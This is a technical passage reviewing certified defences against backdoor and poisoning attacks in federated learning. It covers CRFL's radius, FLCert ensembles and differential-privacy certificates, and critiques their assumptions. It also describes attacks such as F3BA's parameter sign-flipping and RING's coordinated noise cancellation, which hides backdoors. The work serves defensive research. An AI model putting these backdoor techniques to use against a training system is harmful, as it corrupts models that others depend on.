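Suppose that 70% of the noisy copies choose the winning label, 10% the runner-up and 20% other labels. To overturn this result, an attack must produce at least a tie between the winner and the runner-up. The tied vote closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence gives about 36% to each of these two labels and 27% to the rest. Its divergence from the original is 0.316. If the clean and poisoned distributions of models diverge by less than that, the clean run must have the same winner.

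For corrected shares $p_A$ for the winner and $p_B$ for the runner-up, the general threshold is

$$-\ln\!\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right).$$

This part of the proof uses only the model's vote, so it also holds for deep networks. The server only has votes from the model it trained, which may be the poisoned one. Those votes are enough because the guarantee is that the clean and poisoned runs agree.

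In the MNIST example, the attack's divergence of 0.0019 is below the threshold of 0.316. The divergence grows with the square of the trigger's length, so the trigger could be about 12.9 times as long before the guarantee failed. This gives a certified radius of about 1.29.

### The radius formula

Setting the bound on the divergence equal to the threshold and solving for the length of the trigger gives the radius for $R$ attackers:

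$$\text{radius} = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)\sigma^2}{2R\,L^2\,\sum_{i=1}^{R}(a_i s_i \tau_i \lambda_i q_i)^2\;\prod_t \left(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t) - 1\right)}} .$$

The $\sigma$ in the numerator is the noise in the attack round, and the product runs over all rounds after it.

| Factor | Meaning | Value on MNIST | Effect on the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_A, p_B$ | Corrected vote shares of winner and runner-up | Differ for each input | A clearer vote raises it |
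| $\sigma$ | Noise per parameter in the attack round | 0.01 | Doubling it doubles the radius if the vote stays the same |
| $R$ | Number of attackers | 1 | Doubling it halves the radius if all attackers are alike |
| $a$ | Attacker's weight in the average | 1/20 | Doubling it halves the radius |
| $s$ | Scale factor on the attacker's update | 10 | Doubling it halves the radius |
| $\tau$ | Local training steps | 30 | Doubling it halves the radius |
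| $\lambda$ | Local learning rate | 0.001 | Doubling it halves the radius |
| $q$ | Share of each batch that the attacker alters | 5% | Doubling it halves the radius |
| $L$ | Sensitivity of the gradient to a changed example | About 4.12 | Doubling it halves the radius |
| Product over later rounds | Share of the divergence that survives | Almost exactly 1 | A smaller product raises it |

Xie and colleagues do not report the following radii, which are calculated from the formula with the MNIST settings. A vote of 0.7 against 0.1 gives a radius of 1.29. The clearest vote that can be proved with 1,000 copies, 0.941 against 0.059, gives 1.99, which is the largest radius any test image can have under these settings.

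If black pixels have the value 0 and white ones 1, a trigger that turns $k$ black pixels white has length $\sqrt{k}$. A three-pixel trigger has length 1.73, which is within the certified radius for the clearest vote, while a four-pixel trigger has length 2, which is just outside it. The radius for the vote of 0.7 against 0.1 is only large enough for a one-pixel trigger. The trigger in the experiments has length 0.1, the same as brightening four pixels by a twentieth of the full range each.

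If the attacker multiplies its update by 100 instead of 10, both radii shrink by a factor of ten, to 0.13 and 0.20. Xie and colleagues tested an attack with two malicious clients and a scale factor of 100, using a larger value of $L$. If their other settings stayed the same, the largest possible radius in that test was about 0.055, too small to cover the trigger of length 0.1.

### Changed labels and the size of an image

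An attacker who plants a backdoor normally changes labels as well as features. In the MNIST experiment, the attacker relabels every image with the trigger as a 0. The general theorem allows for this, because its constant $L$ can cover changes to an example's features and label together. But the formula Xie and colleagues use to calculate $L$ applies only to two examples with the same label. They say this lets them consider the trigger pattern separately from the label, and that $L$ can be generalised to changed labels.

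How much this omission matters depends on image scaling. Xie and colleagues describe inputs normalised to values between 0 and 1, which limits each pixel, but one step in their derivation of $L$ requires the whole image to have length at most 1. A typical MNIST digit with pixels between 0 and 1 has length about 9.

For images of length 9, the same derivation gives an $L$ nearly seven times as large, and the two radii fall from 1.29 and 1.99 to about 0.19 and 0.29. Both radii still cover the trigger of length 0.1 but no longer cover one white pixel.

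The missing label matters more at this scale. In logistic regression, relabelling an image changes its gradient by $\sqrt{2}$ times the image's length, or about 12.7 for a typical digit. Under the MNIST settings, the proof allows the gradient of each altered example to change by at most 5.3 when the vote is 0.7 against 0.1, and by at most 8.2 for the clearest provable vote. So the proof would not cover the attacker's relabelling, though the attack may still fail because the proof's bounds are pessimistic. Rescaling every image to length 1 reduces the change from relabelling to 1.4, which is within the limit, but then a white pixel no longer has length 1 and the pixel counts above do not apply.

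### What the server has to know about the attacker

To calculate a radius, the server needs the number of attackers, their scale factors, how many training steps they take, their learning rates and the share of examples they alter. It can't observe any of these directly. It could assume a high value for each, but an attacker that controls its own clients can exceed any value the server picks. For example, altering the whole batch instead of 5% of it divides the radius by 20.

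The proof assumes that in the imaginary clean run the same clients multiply their *honest* updates by the same scale factor as in the poisoned run. Xie and colleagues argue that this does not harm the clean model, since it amounts to a higher learning rate for those clients. That is reasonable for moderate factors, but an attacker could change no data and just multiply its honest update by 1,000. Its trigger would have length zero, so the theorem would guarantee that the poisoned run and the "clean" run agree, even if the scaling had ruined both.

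Clipping the global model does not remove the need for these assumptions, because two models of length at most 3 can still be 6 units apart, and the vote of 0.7 against 0.1 tolerates a shift of only 0.008 in the attack round.

Clipping individual updates would help more. If the server clipped every update to a length of about 0.08, one malicious client among 20 could shift the average by at most 0.008 from where its honest update would have put it, however it altered its data. The certificate from CRFL's noise and vote would then cover a single round of attack without any assumption about triggers or scale factors. Certificates based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one client can influence the result, combine clipped updates and noise in a similar way.

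### Convexity

Xie and colleagues tested CRFL on logistic regression, a one-layer model, because its loss is convex and the proof uses convexity to control the local training steps. When the loss is convex, a small enough gradient step on the same data never moves two models further apart, so only the altered examples can increase the difference between the runs. In a deep network, a small initial difference can grow with every step, even on identical data.

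Deep networks also lack a usable value for $L$. Xie and colleagues call computing $L$ efficiently for general neural networks an open question, especially for inputs with many dimensions. One can still run CRFL's clipping, noise and voting on a deep network, and they may well work as a practical defence, but the formula above does not give a certified radius for that network.

### Repeated attacks and rare inputs

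The theorem assumes a single round of attack. Xie and colleagues say the method extends naturally to attacks at regular intervals, by applying the bound to each attack in turn and starting each period with the difference left over from the previous one.

That seems right, but it reduces the radius by an amount they do not calculate. The noise in each round is fresh, so the divergences from separate attacks can be added. If every attack has the same effect and later rounds remove almost none of it, 100 attacks produce 100 times the divergence, and the radius shrinks by a factor of 10, the square root of 100. The vote of 0.7 against 0.1 would then have a radius of 0.13 instead of 1.29. An attacker that the server selects in most rounds can therefore exceed the certified radius with much fainter triggers.

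Their reply about edge-case backdoors, such as the one on Southwest Airlines planes, is more tentative. They suggest that one could treat such an attack as a change to the whole example. The theorem allows this in principle, since it does not require a change to look like a trigger. But with the MNIST settings, the change would be far too large to certify, because two typical digits lie about 10 units apart and the largest provable radius is 1.99.

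### The claim that the radius grows without limit

Since every later round multiplies the divergence by a factor below 1, Xie and colleagues conclude that the radius goes to infinity as training continues. By this reasoning, honest training after the attack gradually removes the backdoor, and after enough rounds the model would tolerate a trigger of any size.

With their MNIST settings, $\rho/\sigma$ is 300 in the attack round. At that value, $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma) - 1$ differs from 1 only after more than 19,000 decimal places, and a computer at ordinary precision stores it as exactly 1. Raising the radius by even 1% would take a number of rounds with more than 19,000 digits. Xie and colleagues noticed that the largest radius in their experiments did not grow with more rounds. Exact arithmetic would not have changed this, although they attribute it to numerical problems with $\Phi$.

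The claim holds if $\rho/\sigma$ stays fixed, but it fails even in theory for the settings used on MNIST. There, $\rho$ increases by 0.1 per round while $\sigma$ stays at 0.01. The factors therefore approach 1 so quickly that their product does not approach zero, and the radius stays below a finite limit however long training lasts.

The CRFL paper advises keeping $\rho/\sigma$ below the value at which extra rounds stop helping. To bring the factor down to 0.99, $\rho/\sigma$ must be about 2.6, which for $\rho = 3$ means noise of 1.16 per parameter. The MNIST model has 7,850 parameters, so the noise vector would typically be 103 units long, about 34 times as long as the model. In the next round, the server would clip this noisy model back to a length of about 3, shrinking what the clients had taught it about 34-fold. With the noise of 0.01 actually used, the noise vector is only about 0.9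 units long.

The experiments are consistent with this. When Xie and colleagues held $L$ fixed, attacks in rounds 10, 20, 40, 43 and 44 led to similar radii, although the earlier attacks left far more rounds for the divergence to shrink. They also measured the distance between a clean model and an attacked one during training, and it fell after the attack. Honest training therefore seems to repair the model, but the proof accounts for almost none of this repair.

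### Xie and colleagues' experiments

Besides MNIST, the tests used EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters, and 1.8 million records from the American lender LendingClub. Clients had similar data in the image tests, but the LendingClub records were divided by state so that clients had different data.

More noise allowed the server to certify larger triggers, but with lower accuracy. More attackers, larger scale factors and larger shares of altered examples reduced the radius, while more clients increased it by diluting the attackers. The formula predicts the direction of these effects, and the server uses it to calculate each radius, so the results mostly confirm that the votes did not behave unexpectedly. More training rounds raised certified accuracy without extending the largest radius, probably because a better-trained model produces clearer votes.

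Xie and colleagues also replaced FedAvg with an aggregation rule called RFA, which moves the model towards the *geometric median* of the updates, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. RFA gives outlying updates little weight. The formula for the radius contains the attacker's weight, so reducing that weight made the radius much larger. They suggest using the radius to measure how robust an aggregation rule is.

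A small weight for the attacker under RFA is not enough to establish the larger radius. The proof compares two runs, and the honest clients' updates cancel out because each has the same weight in both. Under RFA, every client's weight depends on the other updates, so an attacker that changes its own update also changes the honest clients' weights, and their contributions no longer cancel.

### Attacks on CRFL

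*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) tests CRFL against an attack called F3BA. A malicious client finds the roughly 1% of parameters in each layer that matter least for the normal task and flips their signs where this makes the network react more strongly to the trigger. It adjusts the trigger at the same time to strengthen the reaction further. It then trains on a mixture of clean and triggered images and sends its update without scaling it up.

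Four of the 20 clients were malicious, and the data differed from client to client. The experiments trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a deeper network, ResNet-18, on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs with many more classes. With noise of 0.001 per parameter, F3BA's backdoor worked almost 100% of the time, while two earlier attacks failed on Tiny-ImageNet.

Fang and Chen then raised the noise until the calculated radius covered the trigger. This stopped the attack in most rounds but cut the model's accuracy by nearly half compared with plain FedAvg. They still recommend CRFL, along with Bulyan, for models that can tolerate a loss of accuracy.

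These results don't contradict the theorem, because the models were not convex, the attackers took part repeatedly, and they edited parameters directly. However, the direct editing was not always necessary. After 50 rounds under CRFL, training on triggered images alone gave the backdoor 87% success on CIFAR-10, compared with 99% for the full attack. The difference was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where the full attack raised success from 51% to 99%.

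Model size may explain part of the loss of accuracy. The certified shift depends on the noise in each parameter, but the length of the whole noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With noise of 0.01 per parameter, the vector's length is less than 1 in the MNIST model, which has 7,850 parameters, and about 33 in a network with 11 million, roughly the size of ResNet-18.

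*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that, against its attack, CRFL could not certify any test input for triggers longer than 0.0035, about a thirtieth of the length Xie and colleagues used. The radius grew with more clients, as expected, but shrank with more rounds of training, contrary to what Xie and colleagues' claim about long training would suggest. The paper's explanation is that fewer rounds make the attack less persistent. The attacker apparently keeps attacking throughout training, so the formula for a single attack does not strictly apply.

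### Weighting clients before adding noise

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, try to reduce the attacker's influence before CRFL's clipping and noise are applied. In their method, WPCRA, the server compares the clients' past updates and gives less weight to clients whose updates closely resemble another client's, on the theory that attackers with a common goal send similar updates. The server then moves the model towards a weighted geometric median of the updates, clips the model and adds noise. WPCRA uses CRFL's radius formula with the attacker's final weight inserted.

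They tested the method on the LendingClub data with logistic regression. The radii are reported as base-10 logarithms, about 4.5 to 4.6 for the method and roughly −0.3 to 0.4 for CRFL. The method's radii are therefore about 32,000 to 40,000, and CRFL's are about 0.5 to 2.5. In Xie and colleagues' version of the data, each of the 90 features lies between 0 and 1, so two loan records can differ by at most 9.5. Taken literally, a radius of 32,000 would mean that no change to the features of the attacker's examples could affect the prediction.

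Each reported figure is also the largest radius for any input in the test set, so it does not describe a typical prediction. The objection to using RFA in the formula is stronger here, because the server calculates the weights from the whole history of updates. If an attacker's weight is close to zero, the formula gives a very large radius, but the proof holds only if the weights would have been the same without the attack.

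The similarity test has weaknesses too. It can miss a lone attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble, and it can flag two honest banks that resemble each other because their customers are similar. To protect honest clients, Zhou and colleagues include a step that reduces the similarity scores of those who look less suspicious.

### Successors that need access to the training data

More recent certificates remove several of CRFL's restrictions, but they apply to centralised training. Rose and Oprea's framework handles all four of CRFL's limits at once, from the number of poisoned examples to the trigger on the test input. It uses the same kind of reasoning as CRFL's last step, which is that a clear vote must have the same winner under two distributions if the divergence between them is small enough.

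The defender adds noise to the data instead of the model. They draw a random sample from the training set, add noise to its features and perhaps to its labels, and train a model on it. They repeat this 10,000 times for MNIST or 1,000 times for CIFAR-10, then combine the models' predictions by vote. The argument requires no convexity assumption because it treats training as a black box.

Training on random samples greatly reduces the noise needed. Suppose an attacker has altered 600 of 60,000 examples. A random sample of 100 contains one of them on average, so the noise only has to hide about one change. A method that adds noise to the complete training set has to hide all 600, which takes about 24 times as much noise. On a task with only two digit classes, and with changes of up to length 1 in the training and test images, Rose and Oprea still had a certified accuracy above 45% when 2% of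 the training set was poisoned. RAB, an earlier method that uses the complete set, had no useful certified accuracy beyond 0.5%.

In their MNIST experiments, the certificates were much stronger when the change to each example was limited to 1 than when it was unlimited. At a limit of 2, which allows four white pixels, the advantage had almost disappeared. Except against faint triggers, the defender could therefore do about as well by assuming that the attacker can replace its examples entirely.

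A federated server has no training set to sample from, so it cannot use this method as it stands. The clients could sample their data and add the noise themselves, but a malicious client could skip both steps.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) certifies predictions without noise or voting. Alongside ordinary training, the method tracks a lower and an upper limit for each parameter that no permitted attack could push it past. For each batch, it computes how far the gradients could vary across all parameter values within the current limits and all permitted changes to the examples, then widens the limits accordingly. It certifies a prediction if every model within the final limits gives the same label.

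The certificate covers changed labels, deep networks and attacks in every batch, and it has no probability of error. It can also cover arbitrary examples if the trainer clips each example's gradient. Training usually takes less than twice as long as normal. But the calculation requires the training examples, so a federated server could not do it.

The limits also widen quickly because the method assumes the worst case for each parameter separately, even though no single attack could cause the worst case for all of them at once. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual, and their guarantees are weaker for deep networks and for tasks with more than two classes. The permitted number of poisoned examples applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset.

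A follow-up, *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), tightens the limits with more exact optimisation and extends the method to privacy and to the removal of training examples. It also suggests combining the method with ensembles, which train many models on separate parts of the data. On MNIST with changed labels, the 2024 method did no better than such an ensemble at any number of poisoned examples, although the ensemble needed 3,000 models.

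## Certificates that count malicious clients

The ensemble that rivalled Sosnin and colleagues' method trained its models on separate parts of the training data. A federated server holds no data to divide, but it can divide its clients into groups, train a separate global model with each group, and let the models vote on every input. A malicious client can then ruin only the models it helps to train.

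A certificate built on this idea assumes a limit only on the number of malicious clients, so it doesn't need CRFL's assumptions about triggers and scale factors.

### One client, one vote

FLCert comes in two versions, which differ in how the server forms the groups. In the simpler one, the server hashes each client's user ID to a group number from 1 to $N$. Clients cannot change their IDs after registering, so they cannot change groups. Each group trains its own global model with FedAvg or any other aggregation rule.

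Suppose that $n_y$ of the $N$ models vote for the winning label and $n_z$ for the runner-up. If $m$ clients are malicious, they sit in at most $m$ groups. At worst, every one of those groups' models switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner loses $m$ votes and the runner-up gains $m$. The winner stays ahead if $n_y - m > n_z + m$, or

$$m < \frac{n_y - n_z}{2}.$$

With 500 models and a vote of 400 to 60, the certificate covers up to 169 malicious clients. (A fixed rule for breaking ties sometimes allows one more.)

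The proof requires a group with no malicious clients to produce exactly the model it would have produced without the attack, so the server fixes the random seed for each group's training. Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 pairs of seeds and found that the choice of seeds made little difference. As with CRFL, the certificate can be computed from the votes of the actual run, even if that run was attacked, because a label that leads by more than $2m$ votes with $m$ malicious clients present would also have won without them.

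FLCert's certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST, with 100 of 1,000 clients malicious, means that the correct label led by at least about 200 of the 500 votes on 81% of the test digits. That is impressive given that each model learned from only two clients on average, each holding about 60 digits. When the researchers gave half of each digit's examples to a tenth of the clients, so that clients' data differed more, certified accuracy reached at most 74%.

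Such small groups also weaken the privacy that motivates federated learning. In a group of two that uses FedAvg, each client can work out what the other sent by subtracting its own contribution from the change in the group's model.

### Random groups

In the other version, which *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* introduced, the server draws each group of $k$ clients at random from all $n$. A client can belong to several groups or to none. If $m$ clients are malicious, the share of all possible groups that contain none of them is

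$$r = \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The proof again assumes the worst about every other group. Let $p_y$ and $p_z$ be the shares of all possible groups whose models vote for the winner and the runner-up. The winner's share can fall by $1 - r$ and the runner-up's can rise by as much, so the label is safe if

$$p_y - p_z > 2(1 - r).$$

If each group contains 10 of 1,000 clients and the vote is unanimous, the left side is 1, so the certificate requires more than half of all groups to be free of malicious clients. The chance that ten randomly chosen clients are all honest is roughly $(1 - m/n)^{10}$, which drops to one half when $m/n$ is about 6.7%. The exact formula gives 66 clients, so no input can be certified against more than 66 malicious clients, however good the models are.

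The server cannot train every possible group, since even 100 clients form about 17 trillion groups of ten. It therefore trains a sample, typically of 500, and calculates a cautious lower limit for $p_y$ from their votes. In the 2021 experiments, certified accuracy on MNIST was 88% with 20 malicious clients and zero with 61. It reached zero before 66 because of the sampling. For 99.9% confidence across all 10,000 test digits at once, the server can conclude only that at least 96.8% of all groups agree, even when the 500 votes are unanimous. With that figure, the condition holds for at most 60 malicious clients.

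The random version does much worse when few models are trained. On CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues trained only 20. Even if all 20 agreed, that would prove agreement among only about 45% of all groups, less than a majority, so the random version could not certify robustness to even one malicious client. The version with separate groups needs no such estimate and did better there. With many models and many attackers, the random version does better, because malicious clients sometimes land in the same group and so affect fewer groups. For pairs drawn from 1,000 clients, a unanimous vote can tolerate about 29% malicious clients, compared with 25% for 500 separate groups.

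Both versions are *tight*, meaning that for given vote shares, no proof can certify more malicious clients without assuming something about how the groups train their models. But real training methods are rarely as fragile as the proof allows. The proof assumes that one malicious member can change the vote of a group of ten, even if the group uses a median that one member can barely move. Cao and colleagues leave using knowledge of the training method to future work.

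### The cost of an ensemble

When FLCert trains 500 models on separate groups, each client trains only its own group's model, so its work isn't multiplied by 500. Each model also converges sooner than a single shared model because it has to fit only two clients' data. In the experiments, a single model needed about 1,000 rounds with a tenth of the clients in each, so a client took part in about 100 rounds. With the same amount of work per client, FLCert with separate groups reached a certified accuracy of 73% against 100 malicious clients, and further training added only one percentage point.

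The larger burden comes afterwards, because the system has to store all 500 models and run every one of them for each prediction. Cao and colleagues consider this practical if the models are compressed and run in parallel. That seems reasonable for a data centre but less so for a keyboard app on a phone.

The ensemble was also less accurate than a single FedAvg model on all five datasets when there was no attack. Using more groups let the ensemble tolerate more malicious clients, but left each model with less data. Within the groups, FedAvg, trimmed mean and the median gave similar certified accuracy, while Krum did worse because it discards all but one update. FLTrust did best when few clients were malicious, because its server has some clean data of its own, which helps a small group.

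In experiments with actual attacks, a single model did as well as the ensemble or better when few clients were malicious, and the ensemble did better when many were. With FLTrust, both withstood the attacks. An operator who expects one or two malicious clients may therefore get a provable guarantee but a slightly worse model in practice.

### Making any one client hard to notice

Another approach keeps a single population of clients and makes training so noisy that the final model barely depends on any one of them. This is the aim of *differential privacy*, which companies already use to protect people's data. Training is *user-level* $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two sets of clients $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one client, and any set $E$ of possible final models,

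$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta .$$

$M(D)$ is the model produced by randomized training on $D$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one client's presence can make an outcome at most about 10% more likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. To achieve this, the server clips each update to a maximum length $S$, adds the updates up, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to $S$, and divides by the number of clients in the round. Privacy accounting then adds up the privacy loss over all rounds.

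The definition does not ask what the extra client does. It could be a nurse with unusual messages or an attacker who sends the worst possible vector. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turned this into a certificate. (Chulin Xie is also the lead author of the CRFL paper.)

For several attackers, imagine changing the set of clients one at a time. Each step costs a factor of $e^\varepsilon$ and an extra $\delta$, and later factors multiply the allowances from earlier steps. After two steps,

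$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\left(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_2) \in E] + \delta\right) + \delta .$$

After $k$ steps, the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and the allowance is

$$\delta_k = \delta\,(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}) = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

This is *group privacy*. The guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of attackers, which is why the certified numbers below are so small.

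### A stable prediction

Let $F_A$ be the model's average confidence in its top label for some input, taken over all the randomness in training, and let $F_B$ be its average confidence in the runner-up. Group privacy limits how far $k$ attackers can lower $F_A$ and raise $F_B$. The top label stays on top if

$$F_A > e^{2k\varepsilon}F_B + (1 + e^{k\varepsilon})\,\delta_k .$$

The exponent contains a 2 because the attackers can push both labels at once. Solving for $k$ shows that the prediction is safe against every $k$ below

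$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}.$$

Xie and colleagues tested this with 200 clients on an easy version of MNIST that contains only the digits 0 and 1. At their best setting, $\varepsilon \approx 0.63$ and $\delta = 0.0029$, the model still classified 97% of clean digits correctly, and the certificate covered about 4 malicious clients, or 2% of the total. The formula allows little more at this setting, since $K$ would be about 4.5 even if the model had 100% confidence. With an average confidence of 99% in one digit and 1% in the other, the certificate covers 3 attackers, and with 90% and 10%, it covers only one.

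More privacy improves the certificate only up to a point. A smaller $\varepsilon$ limits each attacker's influence, but it requires more noise, which makes the model's predictions less confident. The $\varepsilon$ that certified robustness against the most attackers was about 0.15 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (airplanes and birds) and about 0.22 on a set of tweets. Differences between clients' data lowered the model's accuracy and narrowed the gap between its top two labels, which reduced the largest number of attackers that could be certified against.

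The certificate also applies to an average over many trainings, not to one trained model's output. To estimate that average, Xie and colleagues trained the whole system 1,000 times. In their main figures, they treat the estimate as exact. Allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence lowers $F_A$ and raises $F_B$ by about 0.048 each. By the formula, this reduces the maximum number of malicious clients that can be certified at $\varepsilon = 0.63$ from 4 to 2.

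Each retraining also weakens the method's privacy guarantee. The paper adds up the $\varepsilon$ of each training, so 1,000 trainings at 0.63 have a total $\varepsilon$ of 630, which is too high to protect anyone's privacy. It suggests that operators choose between more trainings for a higher-confidence certificate and fewer for stronger privacy. On CIFAR-10, a compromise between the two certified robustness against 4 malicious clients at 80% confidence, with a total $\varepsilon$ of about 10.

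The server's noise is designed to hide a change of length $S$, the most that adding or removing one client can cause. If a malicious client replaces an honest one, the update can change from one vector of length $S$ to its opposite, a difference of $2S$. Counting this as two steps, removing one client and adding another, is safer but halves the certified number again.

### A limit on the attacker's success

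Xie and colleagues also bound how well an attack can do overall. Suppose the attacker has a cost that it wants to make small, such as the model's loss when inputs carry the trigger and the "correct" answer is the attacker's label. Let $J(D)$ be the average cost after clean training, and let $\bar{C}$ be the highest cost possible. With $k$ attackers, the cost is at least

$$J(D') \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D) - \frac{1 - e^{-k\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta\,\bar{C}.$$

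For example, suppose $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ have their MNIST values, the cost is at most 0.5, and clean training gives a cost of 0.4. Two attackers cannot push the cost below about 0.11, and four cannot push it below about 0.03. The bound therefore meaningfully limits one or two attackers, but four may be able to bring the cost close to zero.

This guarantee keeps improving as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, because more noise limits what the model learns from attackers. The noise also limits what the model learns from honest clients, so the bound means little without the model's accuracy. In experiments, attacks did nearly as much damage as the bound allows when there were few attackers or when they poisoned all their data, but far less when there were many attackers. Multiplying malicious updates by 50 or 100 hardly helped the attackers, because the server clipped the updates.

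### Why imitation does not help

None of these proofs depends on telling malicious updates from honest ones. In an ensemble, an attacker whose updates look exactly like an honest client's still influences only the groups it belongs to. Under differential privacy, it still adds a vector of length at most $S$ to a noisy sum. The proofs bound the damage from any update a client could send, including one made to look honest.

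Differences between honest clients make the models less accurate and the votes closer, so a given prediction can tolerate fewer attackers, but the certificate remains valid. In the 2021 ensemble experiments, certified accuracy was still 83% against 10 malicious clients out of 1,000 when 90% of each digit's examples went to a tenth of the clients.

The ensemble looks like the better choice. It certified 10% of clients on all ten digits, while differential privacy certified about 2% on two digits and required training the full system more times. The main advantage of differential privacy is that some operators already use it and wouldn't need to change their training.

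### Attacks on private federated learning

Two recent studies that seem at first to contradict the privacy certificate concern systems in which clients add the noise themselves, usually because they do not want to trust the server with their raw updates. The noise in these systems is meant to hide a single training example, whereas user-level privacy hides a client's whole contribution.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, attacked three such systems with 2 malicious clients out of 20. In the most effective attack, the malicious clients estimate what the honest ones will send and calculate the upload that moves the average to a model of their choice. They also skip the clipping and noise, since the server cannot check whether clients apply them. On MNIST, this attack raised the error of one system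 from 5% to 89%, about as bad as guessing. A cruder attack, in which the malicious clients trained to increase the loss but still clipped and added noise, raised the error to 85%.

Robust aggregation rules helped only up to a threshold. Wang and colleagues adapted the attack to Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates, and assumed the attacker could read every honest upload. In the two systems that add noise during training, the attack did noticeable damage with 10% malicious clients and raised the error to nearly 80% with 20%. Against trimmed mean, 15% malicious clients raised the error to as much as 90% on MNIST.

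In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the noise to hide backdoors. An attacker who skips the noise plants a strong backdoor but stands out, since every honest update is noisy, while adding the noise hides the attacker but weakens the backdoor. Their attack, RING, avoids this tradeoff by having the malicious clients coordinate. With two attackers, one adds a random vector $z$ to its update and the other subtracts it. Each update looks noisy by itself, but the two vectors cancel when the server adds the updates.

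In general, each of $m$ attackers draws a random vector and subtracts the average of all $m$, so the vectors sum to zero. The resulting noise has a lower variance than honest noise, by a factor of $(m-1)/m$. Two attackers are also fairly easy to detect, because their noise vectors are exact opposites. MESAS, a defence that applies several statistical tests to the updates, limited the backdoor's success rate on MNIST to 4% with two attackers per round, but the rate reached 93% with four.

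When 20% of clients were malicious, RING's backdoors succeeded 90.3% of the time on average across four datasets and six defences that try to detect malicious updates. The average was 57.5% for attackers who added ordinary noise and 51.9% for those who added none. Randomly discarding updates, so that the noise no longer cancelled completely, reduced the model's accuracy more than it reduced the attack's success.

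Li and colleagues present this as a challenge to the belief that differential privacy makes federated learning robust, and they count work on certificates as part of that belief. The challenge is a fair warning to operators who rely on clients' own noise. But RING does not contradict the user-level certificate, which requires a trusted server to clip every update and add the noise itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RING has no client noise to imitate if only the server adds noise. The attack also uses 20% of clients, far above the roughly 2% that the certificate covers.

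Xie and colleagues' second certificate counts poisoned examples and does allow clients to add the noise. It assumes that malicious clients follow the training procedure and change only their data, so it does not cover an attacker who skips the noise or cancels it. Attackers who add ordinary noise come closer to meeting this assumption, but the certificate covered only about 12 poisoned examples on MNIST. In Li and colleagues' experiments, 24 of 120 clients each poisoned half their data, roughly 6,000 examples in total.

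The privacy in these systems is often too weak to certify anything. Wang and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 13$ for two of their systems on MNIST and $\varepsilon = 85$ on CIFAR-10. With $\varepsilon = 13$ and the $\delta$ of 0.00001 that Xie and colleagues use when counting examples, $K$ is below 1 even for a completely certain model, so the formula would not guarantee a prediction against a single poisoned example.

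A stronger guarantee can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. When Li and colleagues had the server add noise on top of the clients' noise, RING's success rate on MNIST fell from 99.9% to 42%, but the model's accuracy fell from 88% to 11%. Accuracy fell this far partly because honest updates carried both layers of noise, while malicious ones carried only the server's. A system in which only the server adds noise would probably lose less accuracy.

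### Fake clients

All these certificates count malicious accounts, and one attacker may control many, so a guarantee against 100 malicious clients may not hold against a single attacker with more than 100 accounts.

With separate groups, the certified number depends on the number of groups, not the number of clients. Five hundred groups can never certify more than about 250 malicious clients, whether there are a thousand clients or a billion. At the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume, an attacker could exceed that limit for about $6,250. The proof gives no guarantee beyond the limit, although an attack may still fail, especially if each group contains two million honest phones.

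Random groups do better in large systems because their limit is a share of all clients. The table gives the largest share that a unanimous vote could certify if the server trained enough models to make sampling error negligible.

| Clients per group | Largest share of malicious clients | Number in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 293 million |
| 10 | 6.7% | 67 million |
| 100 | 0.69% | 6.9 million |
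| 1,000 | 0.069% | 693,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0069% | 69,000 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that, realistically, at most 0.01% of clients send updates of their own design. An ensemble could tolerate that share with groups of up to about 6,900 phones, enough to train a far better model than two phones could. The certified shares may therefore be large enough to be useful in a very large system if the operator keeps out fake accounts. Fake accounts are a more immediate danger in a small system. An app with 1,000 honest users and groups of ten would lose its guarantee once an attacker registered 72 accounts.

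Differential privacy scales less well, because the number of malicious clients it can certify against grows only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Certifying against 100,000 malicious phones would require an $\varepsilon$ of around 0.0001, thousands of times smaller than the one used on MNIST. A larger population makes a small $\varepsilon$ easier to achieve, since the same noise is spread over more clients, but none of the experiments used an $\varepsilon$ near that value.

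Hospitals or banks that train a model together can check who their partners are, so fake clients should be rare. But few real clients take part. If 20 hospitals form ten pairs and each pair trains its own model, a unanimous vote certifies the prediction against four malicious hospitals, but each model has learned from the patients of only two hospitals.

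## Attacks that stay within the spread of honest updates

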